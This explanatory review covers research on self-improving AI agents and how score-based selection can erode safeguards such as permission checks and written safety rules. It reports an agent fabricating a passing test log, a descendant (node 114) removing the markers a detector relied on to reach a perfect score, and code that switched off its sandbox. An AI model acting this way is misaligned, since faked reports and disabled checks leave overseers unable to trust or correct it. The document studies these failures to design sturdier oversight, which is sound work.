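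The improver's notes and score history are part of the editable program, so a later version can rewrite or delete them. The evaluator, the test data, the language model and the number of iterations are outside it. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents is also outside it.

### Does the failure guide the repair?

The Darwin Gödel Machine may improve by diagnosing its failures and fixing their causes, as its design suggests. Its scores could also rise if most edits helped or hurt by chance and selection kept the helpful ones. A preprint by He uses the public logs to compare these explanations.

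The test relies on the system usually picking the failed task at random. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves five of them. If the choice of task did not influence the edit, the chance that the chosen task is among those five would be one in eight. Adding up these chances over many edits gives the number of chosen tasks we would expect to be solved by luck alone.

Six runs produced 145 edits, each prompted by a task the parent agent had failed. The children solved 12 of these tasks (8.3%), compared with the 16.4 expected by chance. They solved 11.6% of their parents' other failed tasks, a difference well within the range of chance. If examining a failure had raised the chance of repairing it by ten percentage points, the test would have detected this 96% of the time.

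The logs may still have been useful. o1 was instructed to propose general improvements, and this test would not detect a change that helps with all failures equally. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 responded to three different failures with the same proposal, to let the editor change a range of lines instead of a whole file. That was a sensible improvement, but o1 might have suggested it after reading almost any log. Some of the SWE-bench edits started from a goal written by the developers, such as avoiding empty patches, instead of a failed task. Those edits changed the score by 0.34 points on average, compared with 0.33 for edits based on a diagnosis.

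Individual edits helped little on average. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The mean gain was 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. In simulated searches where edits had the same spread but no average benefit, the median best score was 51%, close to the real run's 50%. Selection among random changes could therefore have produced the whole rise. However, the simulation took its settings from the same run, so it shows only that this explanation is possible.

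### Better agents and better improvers

In the same logs, edits by high-scoring parent agents did not produce larger gains than edits by low-scoring ones, and the average gain shrank as the lineages got longer. This is only weak evidence that better agents did not become better at making improvements, because the bugs that remain tend to be the hard ones.

Self-editing did have one clear advantage. More of the children worked.

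| Edits that produced a working agent | Agent edits itself | First agent makes every edit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, first half | 43% | 42% |
| SWE-bench, second half | 55% | 23% |
| Polyglot, whole run | 75% | 23% |

The first agent had increasing trouble editing its descendants as their code diverged from its own. Agents that edited themselves kept up with the changes, perhaps because they had inherited better editing tools along with the more complicated code. So the gap between 50% and 39% in the control experiment may come more from the number of surviving candidates than from the quality of each edit. As He points out, this advantage has a limit. If 43% of edits already produce a working agent, raising that share to 100% would produce only about 2.3 times as many working agents.

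The agent gets better at self-improvement only in a narrow sense. It breaks its descendants less often, which leaves more working versions to select from. If it were also finding better ideas, the average gain per edit would rise, and there is no sign of that in these runs.

### When an edit fixes one thing and breaks another

He also ran controlled experiments in which small open language models revised their own written instructions. Here the failure did guide the edit. After a model was shown a question it had got wrong and the right answer, it answered that question correctly with its revised instructions in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance.

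The revisions still made the agent much worse. Its score fell by 19 percentage points on average, and only four of the 27 revised versions beat the original. More than half of the newly wrong answers failed because they ran past the length limit, used the wrong format or had no final answer line. The original instructions included a line telling the model to keep its reasoning short and explaining how to present the answer. In 18 of the 27 revisions, the model rewrote everything and did not keep that line intact. Versions that dropped or altered the line lost 26 points on average, while versions that kept it lost about five.

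Revision helped when the instructions contained a few plainly wrong rules, such as rounding every sum to the nearest ten. The average score rose by 5.4 points, and 21 of 28 revised versions beat their parent. In most of them, the agent changed only the rule it suspected was wrong.

In a second study, He put the rule about the answer's format outside the text the model could edit. Revising sound instructions then lowered the score of one of the models by no more than a point on average. Protecting the rule plausibly explains much of the change, though other differences between the two studies may also have contributed. A model can be good at fixing a problem and still remove an instruction that it had no reason to think about.

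In the second study, Qwen3-4B repaired a failed question 20 percentage points more often after seeing that question than after seeing another of the same kind. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. An agent that wrote and ran programs showed no such effect. Even where feedback led to a repair, the agent did not reliably do better on questions that had played no part in the revisions. These were small models editing short instructions, and larger models may behave differently.

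### SelfSearch

If the details of a failed task contribute so little, an agent might do without test tasks. In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) let agents revise themselves using only records of earlier revisions. Each record contains the agent's reasoning, the tools it used, what happened, and the changes it made to the code. The next version searches these records for things that went badly and changes its own code to deal with them.

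Two lineages ran side by side for ten generations. One had instructions to develop new tools and the other to get better at changing its plans. Each could read the other's latest record. Every successor replaced its parent, with no selection by score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments, the run that used this replacement rule hardly improved.

Yang and colleagues did better, with much newer models. They ran one search with GPT-5.6 models and one with DeepSeek V4 models, then tested the final agents on three benchmarks. The average score of the two lineages rose in all six pairings of search and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the GPT search raised the best result by about 11 points, to 55.1%, and the DeepSeek search raised it by about 8 points, to 73.0%. The DeepSeek search cost $4.03, not counting the final tests. With more reasoning and a very high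 step limit, one of its agents solved 73 of the 89 tasks, as many as Codex, the best of nine harnesses in a public comparison.

The agents also invented tools that helped only with revising agents. In generation 6, one GPT lineage wrote a program for reading the long records of earlier revisions. The other lineage adopted it in the next generation and fixed a remaining problem, that it could return too much text at once. Later versions added filters and linked each result to the action that had caused it. The final agents never used this tool in 269 benchmark tasks, though they often used other new tools, such as one for viewing selected lines. A benchmark score would therefore not reflect the record reader's usefulness, even though the lineages kept using it and building on it.

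To test whether the improver had become more effective, Yang and colleagues ran a separate search in which the first agent made all the edits. On 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the full method averaged 76.2% with GPT and 86.7% with DeepSeek, compared with 74.6% and 83.8% with the fixed improver. These differences amount to 4 and 7 extra successes in 240 attempts. Each figure comes from a single search, so another run might have reversed the differences. The results suggest that the improver got slightly better, but there is too little evidence to rely on.

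SelfSearch protects more of its history than Hyperagents does. A fixed program outside the agent's code runs the model, enforces the limits and records how each version came about. Later agents can read these records but can't alter them, so they can't pass on a false record, though they may still misread one or draw the wrong lesson from it.

### Gains in the harness and gains in the model

These systems change only the harness, and the changes can also help with a different model. The Darwin Gödel Machine developed its best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the original harness solved 19.0%. With o3-mini, the agent solved 33.0% and the original harness 23.0%.

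The harness found on Polyglot, which was developed with o3-mini, transferred much less well, adding only about one percentage point with either of the two Claude models. Perhaps those models lacked the weaknesses it was built to work around. SelfSearch's harnesses also gave modest gains with a different family of models, roughly two to four points on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the model and the lineage.

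Improvements to the models themselves have been larger. SelfSearch's starting agent is adapted from the Darwin Gödel Machine's and has the same shell commands and crude editor. The original solved 20% of its SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The adapted version, with 2026 models, solved 75% to 82% of a set drawn from the same tasks before any search, far above the 50% the Darwin Gödel Machine reached after two weeks. Part of the difference may come from changes to the starting agent, or from newer models having seen these public bugs in training, but better models probably account for most of it.

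A better model is likely to make the agent better at improving agents as well as at its other tasks, since the same model usually writes the edits. Neither gain comes from the search. An archive that stores only code would not record a change of model, so a descendant could become much more capable with no edit in its lineage to explain it. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests that future versions could rewrite their own training scripts and update the model themselves, so a lineage could change its model as well as its code.

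## What does selection by score keep, and what does it discard?

Suppose two versions of the file server described earlier each pass 45 of their 50 tests, but only one still has the permission check, which no test covers. A search that selects by score gives both versions the same chance of becoming a parent.

When selection depends only on score, two versions with the same score have the same chance of being selected, however else they differ. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule also takes into account how many working children each version has, but that number does not depend on the check either.

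Selection doesn't protect a safeguard that has no effect on the score, so the safeguard lasts only until an edit happens to remove it. Many safeguards lower the score. A permission check does so if speed counts, and an agent that stops to ask for confirmation may leave its task unfinished. The search will tend to build more often on versions without these safeguards unless the evaluator includes requests that the program should refuse.

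An edit that makes a real improvement can also remove a safeguard. Suppose an edit rewrites the deletion code to run twice as fast but leaves out the check. The search accepts or rejects each version as a whole, so it keeps the faster code and loses the check.

### Two illustrative calculations

Both of these calculations use invented numbers. The first concerns a safeguard that the evaluator does not measure. Suppose each accepted edit has a 2% chance of removing it, independently of the others, and no later edit puts it back. The chance that it survives 50 edits is:

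0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Suppose each edit has a 2% chance of removing a safeguard that the score doesn't measure. The safeguard is more likely than not to be gone after 35 edits. If the program has five such safeguards, each with the same independent risk, the chance that all of them survive 50 edits is under 1%.

The real rate will depend on the system and the safeguard. Code from the Self-Taught Optimizer switched off its sandbox in 0.42% of cases, and at that rate a safeguard would survive 50 edits about 81% of the time. The small models that rewrote their own instructions failed to keep a useful line intact in 18 of 27 revisions. Only the edits in a single lineage count, and there may be far fewer of them than in the whole run. With a 2% chance of loss per edit, a safeguard would survive ten edits 82% of the time. An archive may still hold an older version with the safeguard, but someone has to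 notice the loss.

The second calculation concerns luck. Suppose 20 agents are equally good, each with a 50% chance of passing any task, and a search scores each of them on 60 tasks. Their scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so:

expected best score ≈ 50% + 1.87 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 62%

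With 60 tasks, the winner's score overstates its ability by 12 points. With 600 tasks, the error would be about 4 points. Twelve is towards the high end for 60 tasks because real tasks differ in difficulty, and an agent's score varies less by chance when it nearly always passes the easy tasks and fails the hard ones.

Luck also weakens tests that do cover a safeguard. Suppose one of the 60 tasks tests the permission check, which one agent has and another lacks. The agent with the check always passes that task, the agent without it always fails, and the two are equally good at the other 59. The agent without the check will still get the higher total about 39% of the time, because the check counts for only one task in 60. Developers can avoid this by requiring agents to pass the test before they enter the archive, as SEVerA does with its proofs, so that passing other tasks cannot make up for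 failing it.

### The falsified test log

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn that self-improvement could worsen unintended behaviour over successive generations if the benchmark leaves out properties such as safety. In a separate experiment, they saw an agent game a score designed to correct one of its faults.

The agent's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. This tended to happen in very long conversations. In one example, the agent had changed part of Django, a framework for building websites, and needed to run the tests. Without running any, it wrote out a test command and a report that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, then explained that this speed was to be expected. According to Sakana AI, the false log became part of the text that the model worked from, and the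 agent later proceeded as though its changes had passed.

The researchers then ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations with a new score, testing each agent on three programming tasks. On each task, an agent earned one point if its log contained no invented tool use, and a second if it also used a tool every time it called the model. To detect invented tool use, the initial agent's code added markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call.

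One descendant, node 96, averaged 1.67 points. Its lineage had first improved the logging and then tried several fixes, such as deleting invented tool calls from the model's text. Another, node 114, reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits. It had stopped writing the markers that the detector looks for, despite instructions not to change them, so the model could still invent tool results undetected.

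In a code comment, the agent wrote that this edit was meant to use a structured format instead of text markers, which reads like ordinary tidying. The agent may not have been trying to cheat. If some edit can disable a detector, a search that tries enough edits may well find it, and selection by score will then favour it. Here, node 114 scored higher than node 96, which had made some real progress.

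The false test report was a record-keeping failure. The model's claims and the tools' real results went into the same log, and the agent had no separate record of which tools had run. The programming benchmark would not have caught the false report either, because it runs its own tests on the finished patch. An agent that falsely claims to have run tests loses no points if its patch works.

Node 114's perfect score came from a flaw in the scoring. The agent could not see the detector's code while editing itself, but the detector relied on markers that came from code the agent could edit. EURISKO's rule H59 had raised its own Worth in much the same way, by writing to a list that its Worth depended on.

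A better record of the facts would probably have prevented both failures. If a fixed program ran the tools and kept its own list of calls and results, the agent and the detector could both check a claimed test run against that list, and the detector wouldn't need to look for markers. The model might still write a false log, but neither the agent nor the detector would have to rely on it.

The researchers could trace the problem because the archive keeps a record, out of the agents' reach, of the edit that produced each agent. They could therefore look up the change that had removed the markers. This was easy with only two edits in the lineage. It would take much longer with a hundred, and in either case someone has to check the record. Sakana AI says that more work is needed to prevent such attempts.

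### Hidden tests and outside evaluators

Zhang and colleagues hid the functions that checked for invented tool use because agents gamed the score more often when they could see these functions, though the paper does not give the rates. Hiding a test makes it harder to write code that only fits the test, but an edit can still defeat a test the agent has never seen, as happened with node 114.

Developers can also hold some tasks back from the search and use them only to measure the winner. In the calculation above, the lucky winner would be expected to score 50% on 60 fresh tasks, so the extra 12 points would disappear. This works only if the fresh tasks play no part in the choice. If the developers ran all 20 agents on them and picked the best, they would be selecting for luck again. Held-out tasks also don't protect a safeguard that none of them tests. A hidden test suite with no unauthorised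 requests would still give the two file servers the same score.

An agent can't rewrite an evaluator that sits outside the editable code, but whatever the evaluator reads needs protection too. An experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) shows a good way to do this. It reuses the robot task from Hyperagents, in which an agent writes a reward function and a fixed program trains the robot with it. The same program then grades the robot's walking by its own measure, so the agent's function affects what the robot learns but has no part in the grading.

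Even a secure evaluator may stop being useful once the agents are good enough. In another experiment, an agent wrote research papers and a fixed reviewer agent decided which to accept. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers used to score the writer, although only half of the real papers in the researchers' dataset had been accepted. When every good candidate gets full marks, selection by score can no longer favour the best ones. Like the unmeasured safeguard, the quality of the papers can then get worse in any way that the reviewer does not penalise. In an article about the same project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues compare such an agent to a student who studies only for one exam.

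### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Their solution is to improve the evaluator during the search. They named the system after the biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 Red Queen hypothesis, that species have to keep evolving because their competitors do. Van Valen named it after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

Each entry in the archive is a workspace that contains agents for the tasks, evaluators that judge their work, and a meta-agent that can edit everything in the workspace, including itself. The program that runs the search and calculates the scores stays fixed. The search chooses parents by their descendants' results, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does.

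The system divides a run into epochs. During an epoch, the evaluator in use cannot change, so every agent faces the same standard. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewing, the anchor consists of real papers with their accept or reject decisions. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the current evaluator with its rivals, using a deliberately cautious estimate of accuracy:

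estimate = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

S and F are the numbers of anchor examples the evaluator has judged correctly and incorrectly. The Beta distribution describes how likely each possible accuracy is given those results, and the true accuracy probably exceeds its 5th percentile. Suppose the current reviewer has judged 40 of 50 papers correctly and a rival 9 of 10. Their 5th percentiles are about 69% and 64%, so the current reviewer stays, although the rival's raw accuracy is higher. A rival that judged 45 of 50 correctly would replace it.

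After replacing an evaluator, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one and keeps scores from fixed tests. Otherwise it would rank agents partly by a standard it no longer uses. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking hardly changed after a replacement, and the replacements eventually stopped. Once scores are deleted, the system has to grade old work again. To limit this regrading, each epoch is twice as long as the one before, so the total amount grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

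### What the moving evaluator achieved

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a similar search in which the evaluators never changed. The table gives results on work that neither search had used.

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 long programming tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, 166 programming exercises | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted, average of four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
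| Proofs, average grade out of 7 from three automated graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

In the programming experiments, each agent's score combined the benchmark's tests with the verdicts of an evolving code reviewer. The two agents performed similarly, solving 23 and 21 tasks on DeepSWE and 119 and 116 on Polyglot. Each figure comes from a single search, so another run might have reversed either result. The Red Queen search did find its best Polyglot agents at a lower cost.

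The reviewer's verdicts probably contributed little to the DeepSWE result. The run had replaced its reviewer three times before it produced the winning agent, but the reviewers used up to that point accepted more than nine in ten of the failing patches they judged, and about the same share of working ones. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such verdicts give the search almost no information. Part of the gain may have come from edits that changed the reviewer and the programming agent together. For example, the first edit in the winning lineage rewrote the reviewer and gave the programming agent a checklist of what the task required.

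The improvement in paper writing was much larger. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search and could have favoured that search's writer, but without that reviewer the average acceptance rates are still 43.7% for the Red Queen writer and 25.7% for the other. No human experts judged the papers. The strictest automated reviewer accepted 5% of the Red Queen writer's papers and 1% of the other writer's.

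In proof writing, the choice of graders matters more. With all three graders counted, the Red Queen prover seems to have beaten a human-designed prover, which averaged 4.07. One of those graders had evolved alongside the Red Queen prover, and the other two put the human-designed prover slightly ahead, 4.08 to 4.03. They gave the prover from the fixed-evaluator search 3.60.

The evaluation can also change when the tasks change, even if the judge stays the same. In the robot experiment, the system began with ordinary walking and later put obstacles in the robot's path. The final agents then wrote reward functions for jumping, which they had not practised. All five runs produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five when the tasks stayed the same.

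### Correcting a lenient reviewer

The researchers also used the change of evaluator to correct a bias. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted papers written by AI between 1.42 and 1.91 times as often as papers written by people. In the Red Queen search, the system therefore collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. A new reviewer's objective was:

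Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

Here p₊ is the reviewer's accuracy on anchor papers that deserve acceptance, p₋ is its accuracy on those that deserve rejection, and r is the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects. A reviewer that rejected everything would score 0 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and one that accepted everything would also score 1/2. To score higher, a reviewer has to tell good papers from bad ones.

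The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of the papers from the Red Queen writers and 32% of a held-out set of real papers. Half of the real papers had originally been accepted, so the reviewer was now too strict with human authors as well. Its accuracy on the real papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewers the same search had found earlier and 88% for the lenient reviewer.

### What holds the standard steady?

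Chen and colleagues reserve the term open-ended recursive self-improvement for systems that change both themselves and their criteria for improvement, with no fixed outside anchor. The Red Queen Gödel Machine doesn't meet this definition because, although its evaluators can change, the meta-agent cannot edit the anchor or the rule for comparing evaluators. Iacob and colleagues prove that if the system measures each evaluator's performance on the anchor exactly, every replacement must perform better on it than the last. If the measurements can be off by up to η, a replacement may be worse by up to 2η. With errors of five percentage points, a new evaluator could be ten points less accurate than the old one.

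The proof covers only the anchor, and agents may produce work quite unlike the examples in it. Each of the lenient DeepSWE reviewers was promoted for scoring better on the anchor than its predecessor. Only the last reviewer in that run could usefully separate working patches from failing ones. Of the patches that it and an earlier reviewer both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with the earlier reviewer's 85%. It was also much harsher on the working patches, accepting 47% compared with 89%.

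Collecting papers to reject weakens the guarantee further, because the collection changes after each replacement and a quarter of a new reviewer's score depends on it. Even during an epoch, an evaluator whose code and instructions do not change may start giving different verdicts if the company that supplies its language model updates the model.

Iacob and colleagues also point out that a weak or biased anchor lets the evaluators drift, while a good one limits them to the distinctions it already contains. An evaluator can therefore lose its rules just as a program can lose its safeguards. On Polyglot, the anchor was a set of proposed code changes that human reviewers had accepted or rejected, and the search replaced its code reviewer three times. The second replacement was instructed to check each change in a set order, starting with its intended effect. The third came from a different branch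 and did not inherit those instructions. For files that appear to hold credentials, it had its own rule to fail a change only if it exposed a real secret or gave a dangerous permission. If no example in the anchor depends on that rule, a later reviewer could lose it without scoring lower, and might then approve a patch that lets anyone delete files.

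## What happens to permissions when agents are optimised over generations?

An edit can leave a permission check in place and still stop it from working. Suppose the file server described earlier queries a central permission service before every deletion. This is slow, so the improver changes the server to save each response together with the version number of the user's token, a digital pass that records what the user may do. Before the next deletion, the server looks up the token's version number, which is quick, and uses the saved response unless the number has changed, in which case it queries the permission service again.

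Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, use a program like this as their main example. In one experiment, a full permission check takes 12 units, a look-up of the version number takes 1, and the protected action takes 1. Ten deletions with a full check each time take 10 × (12 + 1) = 130 units, while ten deletions with one full check and ten look-ups take 12 + 10 + 10 = 32. As long as every change in a user's permission also changes the version number, the server that uses look-ups does exactly what the original did and passes every test.

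Then the company introduces delegated permission. Priya, a manager, may delete project files, and she delegates this permission to Tom, a contractor. When Priya changes jobs, the company withdraws her permission, and Tom's should lapse with it. But nobody has changed Tom's own token, so its version number stays the same and the optimised server keeps deleting files for him. The original server would have checked with the permission service and refused his requests.

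The saved answer correctly recorded that Tom had permission when the server last checked. The server wrongly treated that record as authority to act now. The shortcut was safe when the search accepted it, so this safeguard, unlike those described earlier, was not lost because of a weak test.

### The testbed

Zhang and colleagues built four families of small tasks in which a program has to decide whether it may act.

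| Task | The program may act only if |
|---|---|
| Session authorisation | The user has permission now and nobody has revoked the session |
| Filesystem containment | The path, after any links, leads inside the permitted folder |
| Tool approval | A current approval covers this tool, resource and amount, and has uses left |
| User consent | A simulated user has agreed to this action and the agreement still holds |

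Each test is a stream of events that mixes requests with changes such as revocations. The environment itself records every protected effect, so a program can't hide an unauthorised action by leaving it out of its output. A program is "safe" if it causes no unauthorised effects and "fully correct" if it also completes all the permitted work, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

The editors were five language models whose weights and instructions stayed fixed during a search. They were told to follow every permission rule while making the program either cheaper to run or easier to maintain. Nobody asked for weaker checks, and there was no attacker.

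Every search began with a correct program, which Zhang and colleagues call the founder. In each generation the editor wrote two revisions, u₁ and u₂, and the system tested them alongside the current program, wₜ₋₁. Under what they call the keep rule, it then chose the next program to run:

Aₜ = those of wₜ₋₁, u₁ and u₂ that pass the required tests

wₜ = the best program in Aₜ, if Aₜ contains any

wₜ = wₜ₋₁, if Aₜ is empty

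"Best" usually meant cheapest. The last line turned out to matter a great deal, though it looks harmless because it only stops a bad revision from replacing the current program.

### A change in what permission depends on

To reproduce the story of Priya and Tom, the researchers ran 72 searches with three editors: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder. Every version had to pass all the tests from the start. After four generations, the researchers added a new dependency. In half of the searches, permission now also depended on grants further up a chain of delegation. In the other half, it depended on the classification of a resource, which could rise above what a token allowed even if the token didn't change. The editors received the new rules and new tests at the same time.

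Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 were now unsafe. Sonnet's programs tended to fail in the opposite direction, by not completing permitted work, and Qwen's stayed correct. All 72 founders were still fully correct. They faced the same new rules, so the failures came from what the optimised programs had assumed about the old ones. (The researchers decided to add more searches after seeing the first results, which can bias a study, but GPT's failure rate was about the same in both batches, 7 of 8 and then 15 of 16.)

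When the editor kept revising the current program, the selected programs were safe again within one generation. The outcome was very different when the system chose from an archive using scores recorded before the change. The researchers tried retesting the parent programs, the program the system selected to run, both, or neither. The table shows how many of the 72 searches ended with an unsafe program. The independent tests, which played no part in the search, used longer chains of delegation and new combinations of events.

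| What the system retested under the new rules | Unsafe on the original suite, as expanded | Unsafe on independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 23 |
| Parents only | 22 | 23 |
| The program to run only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Retesting parents gave the editor sound code to work from but did not change which programs the system ran. Without any retesting, the system ran an unsafe program in 132 generations. In 123 of those, a new revision that passed the current tests was already available.

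Having passed the old tests is also not a good reason to trust a backup. For each search, the researchers took the most recent program that had passed every test under the old rules. Under the new rules, 20 of these 72 programs were unsafe and another 15 failed in other ways. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues more generally that a system has to check safety when it accepts an update and again when a later version reuses it.

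### Stale scores

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether existing search software has this problem. They ran OpenEvolve's controller and database on their tasks, along with three functions from the Darwin Gödel Machine that choose parents, update the archive and calculate scores. This tests these systems' rules for reusing old programs, but not the whole Darwin Gödel Machine, since the editor and the tasks were different.

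Half of the 48 searches used GPT-5.6 Sol and half used Sonnet, and the new dependency appeared after eight rounds. When the system ranked its archive by the recorded scores, it chose an unsafe program in 22 of the 48 searches, all of them GPT searches. (The previous experiment also had 22 unsafe GPT programs, but this is a coincidence.) Those 22 programs still ranked first after 100 rounds. Each of the 22 archives also contained a fully correct program.

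For example, in the third round of one search, GPT wrote a program that saved permissions in the way described above and scored 0.10765. The program would have scored zero after the rules changed, but the system did not recalculate its score, so correct programs from rounds 9 and 13 ranked below it until the end. When the researchers refreshed the scores, the system switched to the program from round 13 before the editor had written any more code.

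In a matched comparison, all the scores were refreshed at round 20 and the search continued to round 60. The table shows the same 48 searches with and without the refresh.

| Result at round 60 | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, original suite | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct, original suite | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe, independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct, independent tests | 6 | 43 |

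The three remaining failures came from gaps in the tests. One of those programs saved a separate decision for each request but one version number for all of them. If permissions changed and the program then rechecked request A, it updated the shared number, so the old decision about request B looked current and the program acted on it. The original suite had no test with events in that order.

In a further task built around Casbin, a real policy engine, 12 of 24 searches ended with an unsafe program when they used old scores, and none did when they used current tests. Sonnet produced the failures this time, so they don't seem to be specific to one model. The Red Queen Gödel Machine guards against a similar mistake by deleting old scores when it replaces an evaluator. In the Casbin task, the permission rules had changed, and a system can refresh its scores only if something signals that change.

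### When every candidate fails

An unsafe program can survive even when its scores are up to date. Suppose the tests show that the current program acts without permission, and the editor proposes two repairs that also fail. Under the keep rule, the system goes on running the current program even though the tests have just shown it to be unsafe.

The researchers tested this with 42 programs that had already failed. GPT and Sonnet each wrote two repairs for each program. Both repairs also failed in 6 of GPT's cases and 8 of Sonnet's. In all 14 cases, the keep rule left the unsafe program running, while a fallback rule that returned to the founder restored safety. This result follows almost directly from the two rules, but it is easy to overlook because a log full of rejected candidates looks like evidence that the safety check is working.

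How often the system runs an unsafe program depends heavily on the editor. In a follow-up of 198 searches, it did so 346 times after full testing had begun. Each time, it had rejected both revisions and kept the same code. Qwen was the editor in 345 of these cases, Sonnet in one and GPT in none. A better editor makes this rarer, but someone still has to decide what the system should do when it happens.

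Returning to the founder is not always possible. In another 24 searches, the researchers added a requirement for a receipt, which made every stored program invalid, including the founder. The only safe choice was to run nothing until a valid program existed. In 23 of these searches, the editor produced one in the next generation. The remaining search took two generations, and during the extra one the keep rule ran an unsafe program while the alternative rule paused. A pause also stops permitted work, which would be a serious drawback for some users.

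### Which version to repair

A system can also run one program while it revises another. The researchers compared two starting points for repairing the same 42 failed programs, this time using the three weaker editors that had produced them (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder). The editor revised either the failed program or the founder, with the same tests, failure information and keep rule. After six generations, 14 of the 42 searches remained unsafe when the editor revised the failed program, compared with 1 when it revised the founder.

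One of the repairs suggests why. A program had saved a user's consent and, before each action, checked that the consent covered the action, had uses left and had not expired. It didn't check whether anything had changed since the user agreed. Given two requests to publish, a withdrawal of consent, and two more requests, it published all four times. The repaired program has one more condition, which compares the time of the saved consent with the current state. It published twice and refused twice, but took 50 units to run instead of 16 because it asked the user every time. An editor that starts from the failed program has to work out which condition is missing, while one that starts from the founder only has to avoid breaking what is already there. This plausibly explains the difference, although the experiment doesn't isolate it.

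Most of the gap came from Qwen. Devstral repaired its programs from either starting point. When GPT and Sonnet revised the same 42 failed programs, GPT left none unsafe and Sonnet left one, so a strong editor seems to gain little by going back to the founder. But even these two sometimes failed at the first attempt, and without a fallback the system ran faulty programs in the meantime.

### What the safe searches saved

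A search can easily preserve safety if it achieves nothing, so Zhang and colleagues also measured how much cheaper the final program was than its founder. In their main study, they ran 288 searches for 12 generations under each of several conditions. In the first three conditions below, the system used only half of the test categories until the fourth generation, and tests of changes in permission were among those left out.

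| Condition | Fully correct at the end, of 288 | Mean saving |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the current program | 193 | 60.9% |
| Revise the founder | 269 | 47.9% |
| Revise the current program, block unauthorised actions | 253 | 47.9% |
| Return to an earlier version that passes current tests | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from the first generation | 288 | 43.4% |

The largest saving was overstated, because about a third of the programs that produced it no longer did the job. On the consent tasks, the cost fell in 60 of the 61 generations in which an unsafe program replaced a safe one. Asking for permission adds to the cost, and the search had produced programs that asked less. Blocking unauthorised actions as the program ran prevented any harm, but the program could still fail to complete permitted work.

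The savings of over 43% leave out the cost of testing. If each version handles only one batch of work before the next replaces it, testing costs more than the optimisation saves. With 100 batches per version, the whole search, including tests, cost 63% to 65% of what the founder would have cost. These figures count calls to services such as the permission check and exclude the cost of running the language models.

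The comparison with the founder also overstates the searches' savings. Half of the founders made deliberately redundant checks, so some of the saving came from removing those. In the experiment with refreshed scores, the final programs saved a median of 47.9% compared with a redundant founder, but only 16.6% compared with a program that made one full check per request. The smaller figure is probably closer to what a team with sensibly written code could expect.

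Zhang and colleagues note that they built the tasks themselves, and that every search had a correct founder, permission rules written by someone outside the system, and tests that were accurate for whatever they covered. The editors never changed. Any of this might work differently in a system such as Hyperagents, where the improver evolves too.

They also found no clear effect in a more realistic setting. They optimised the notes and conversation history of customer service agents for airlines and shops, then showed the agents conversations in which a customer withdraws permission for a change. The agents never proposed to go ahead with the change immediately after the withdrawal, but even before optimisation they sometimes lost track of it later. Unoptimised agents proposed the change in 42 of 224 cases after four further exchanges about something else, and in 21 after twelve exchanges.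 After six generations of optimisation, these numbers were 40 and 17.

### Permissions written as instructions

The programs in the testbed were code, but many agents have their limits written in ordinary language, in prompts and notes that the improver can edit. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) therefore studied an assistant whose notes held login details for several apps, sometimes including another user's. Four written rules were meant to stop it from using these details. With the main model, two of the rules were each enough on their own, so deleting one caused almost no visible harm while the other remained. A system that tested only the agent's current behaviour had no reason to reject the deletion.

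Most of the experiments were stress tests in which each generation proposed to delete one rule. When the system kept any edit that raised the score on 40 tasks, five of six runs ended without adequate protection. Requiring a statistically significant gain prevented this in all six. But that requirement failed when a rule really did lower the agent's success rate. In a second environment, where a safeguard lowered success by about 15 percentage points, all six agents stayed protected when edits were tested on 20 tasks, but all six lost protection when edits were tested on 40. A larger test is better at detecting small gains, including the gain from dropping a safeguard.

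The lost rules can matter later if the model changes. After three deletions, one agent misused login details in only 2.5% of runs with its original model, but in 57.5% with a weaker model and the same instructions. An operator might cause this just by switching to a cheaper model. So and colleagues found that they could preserve the overlapping protection either by preventing the improver from changing the safety text or by testing what would happen if each remaining rule failed.

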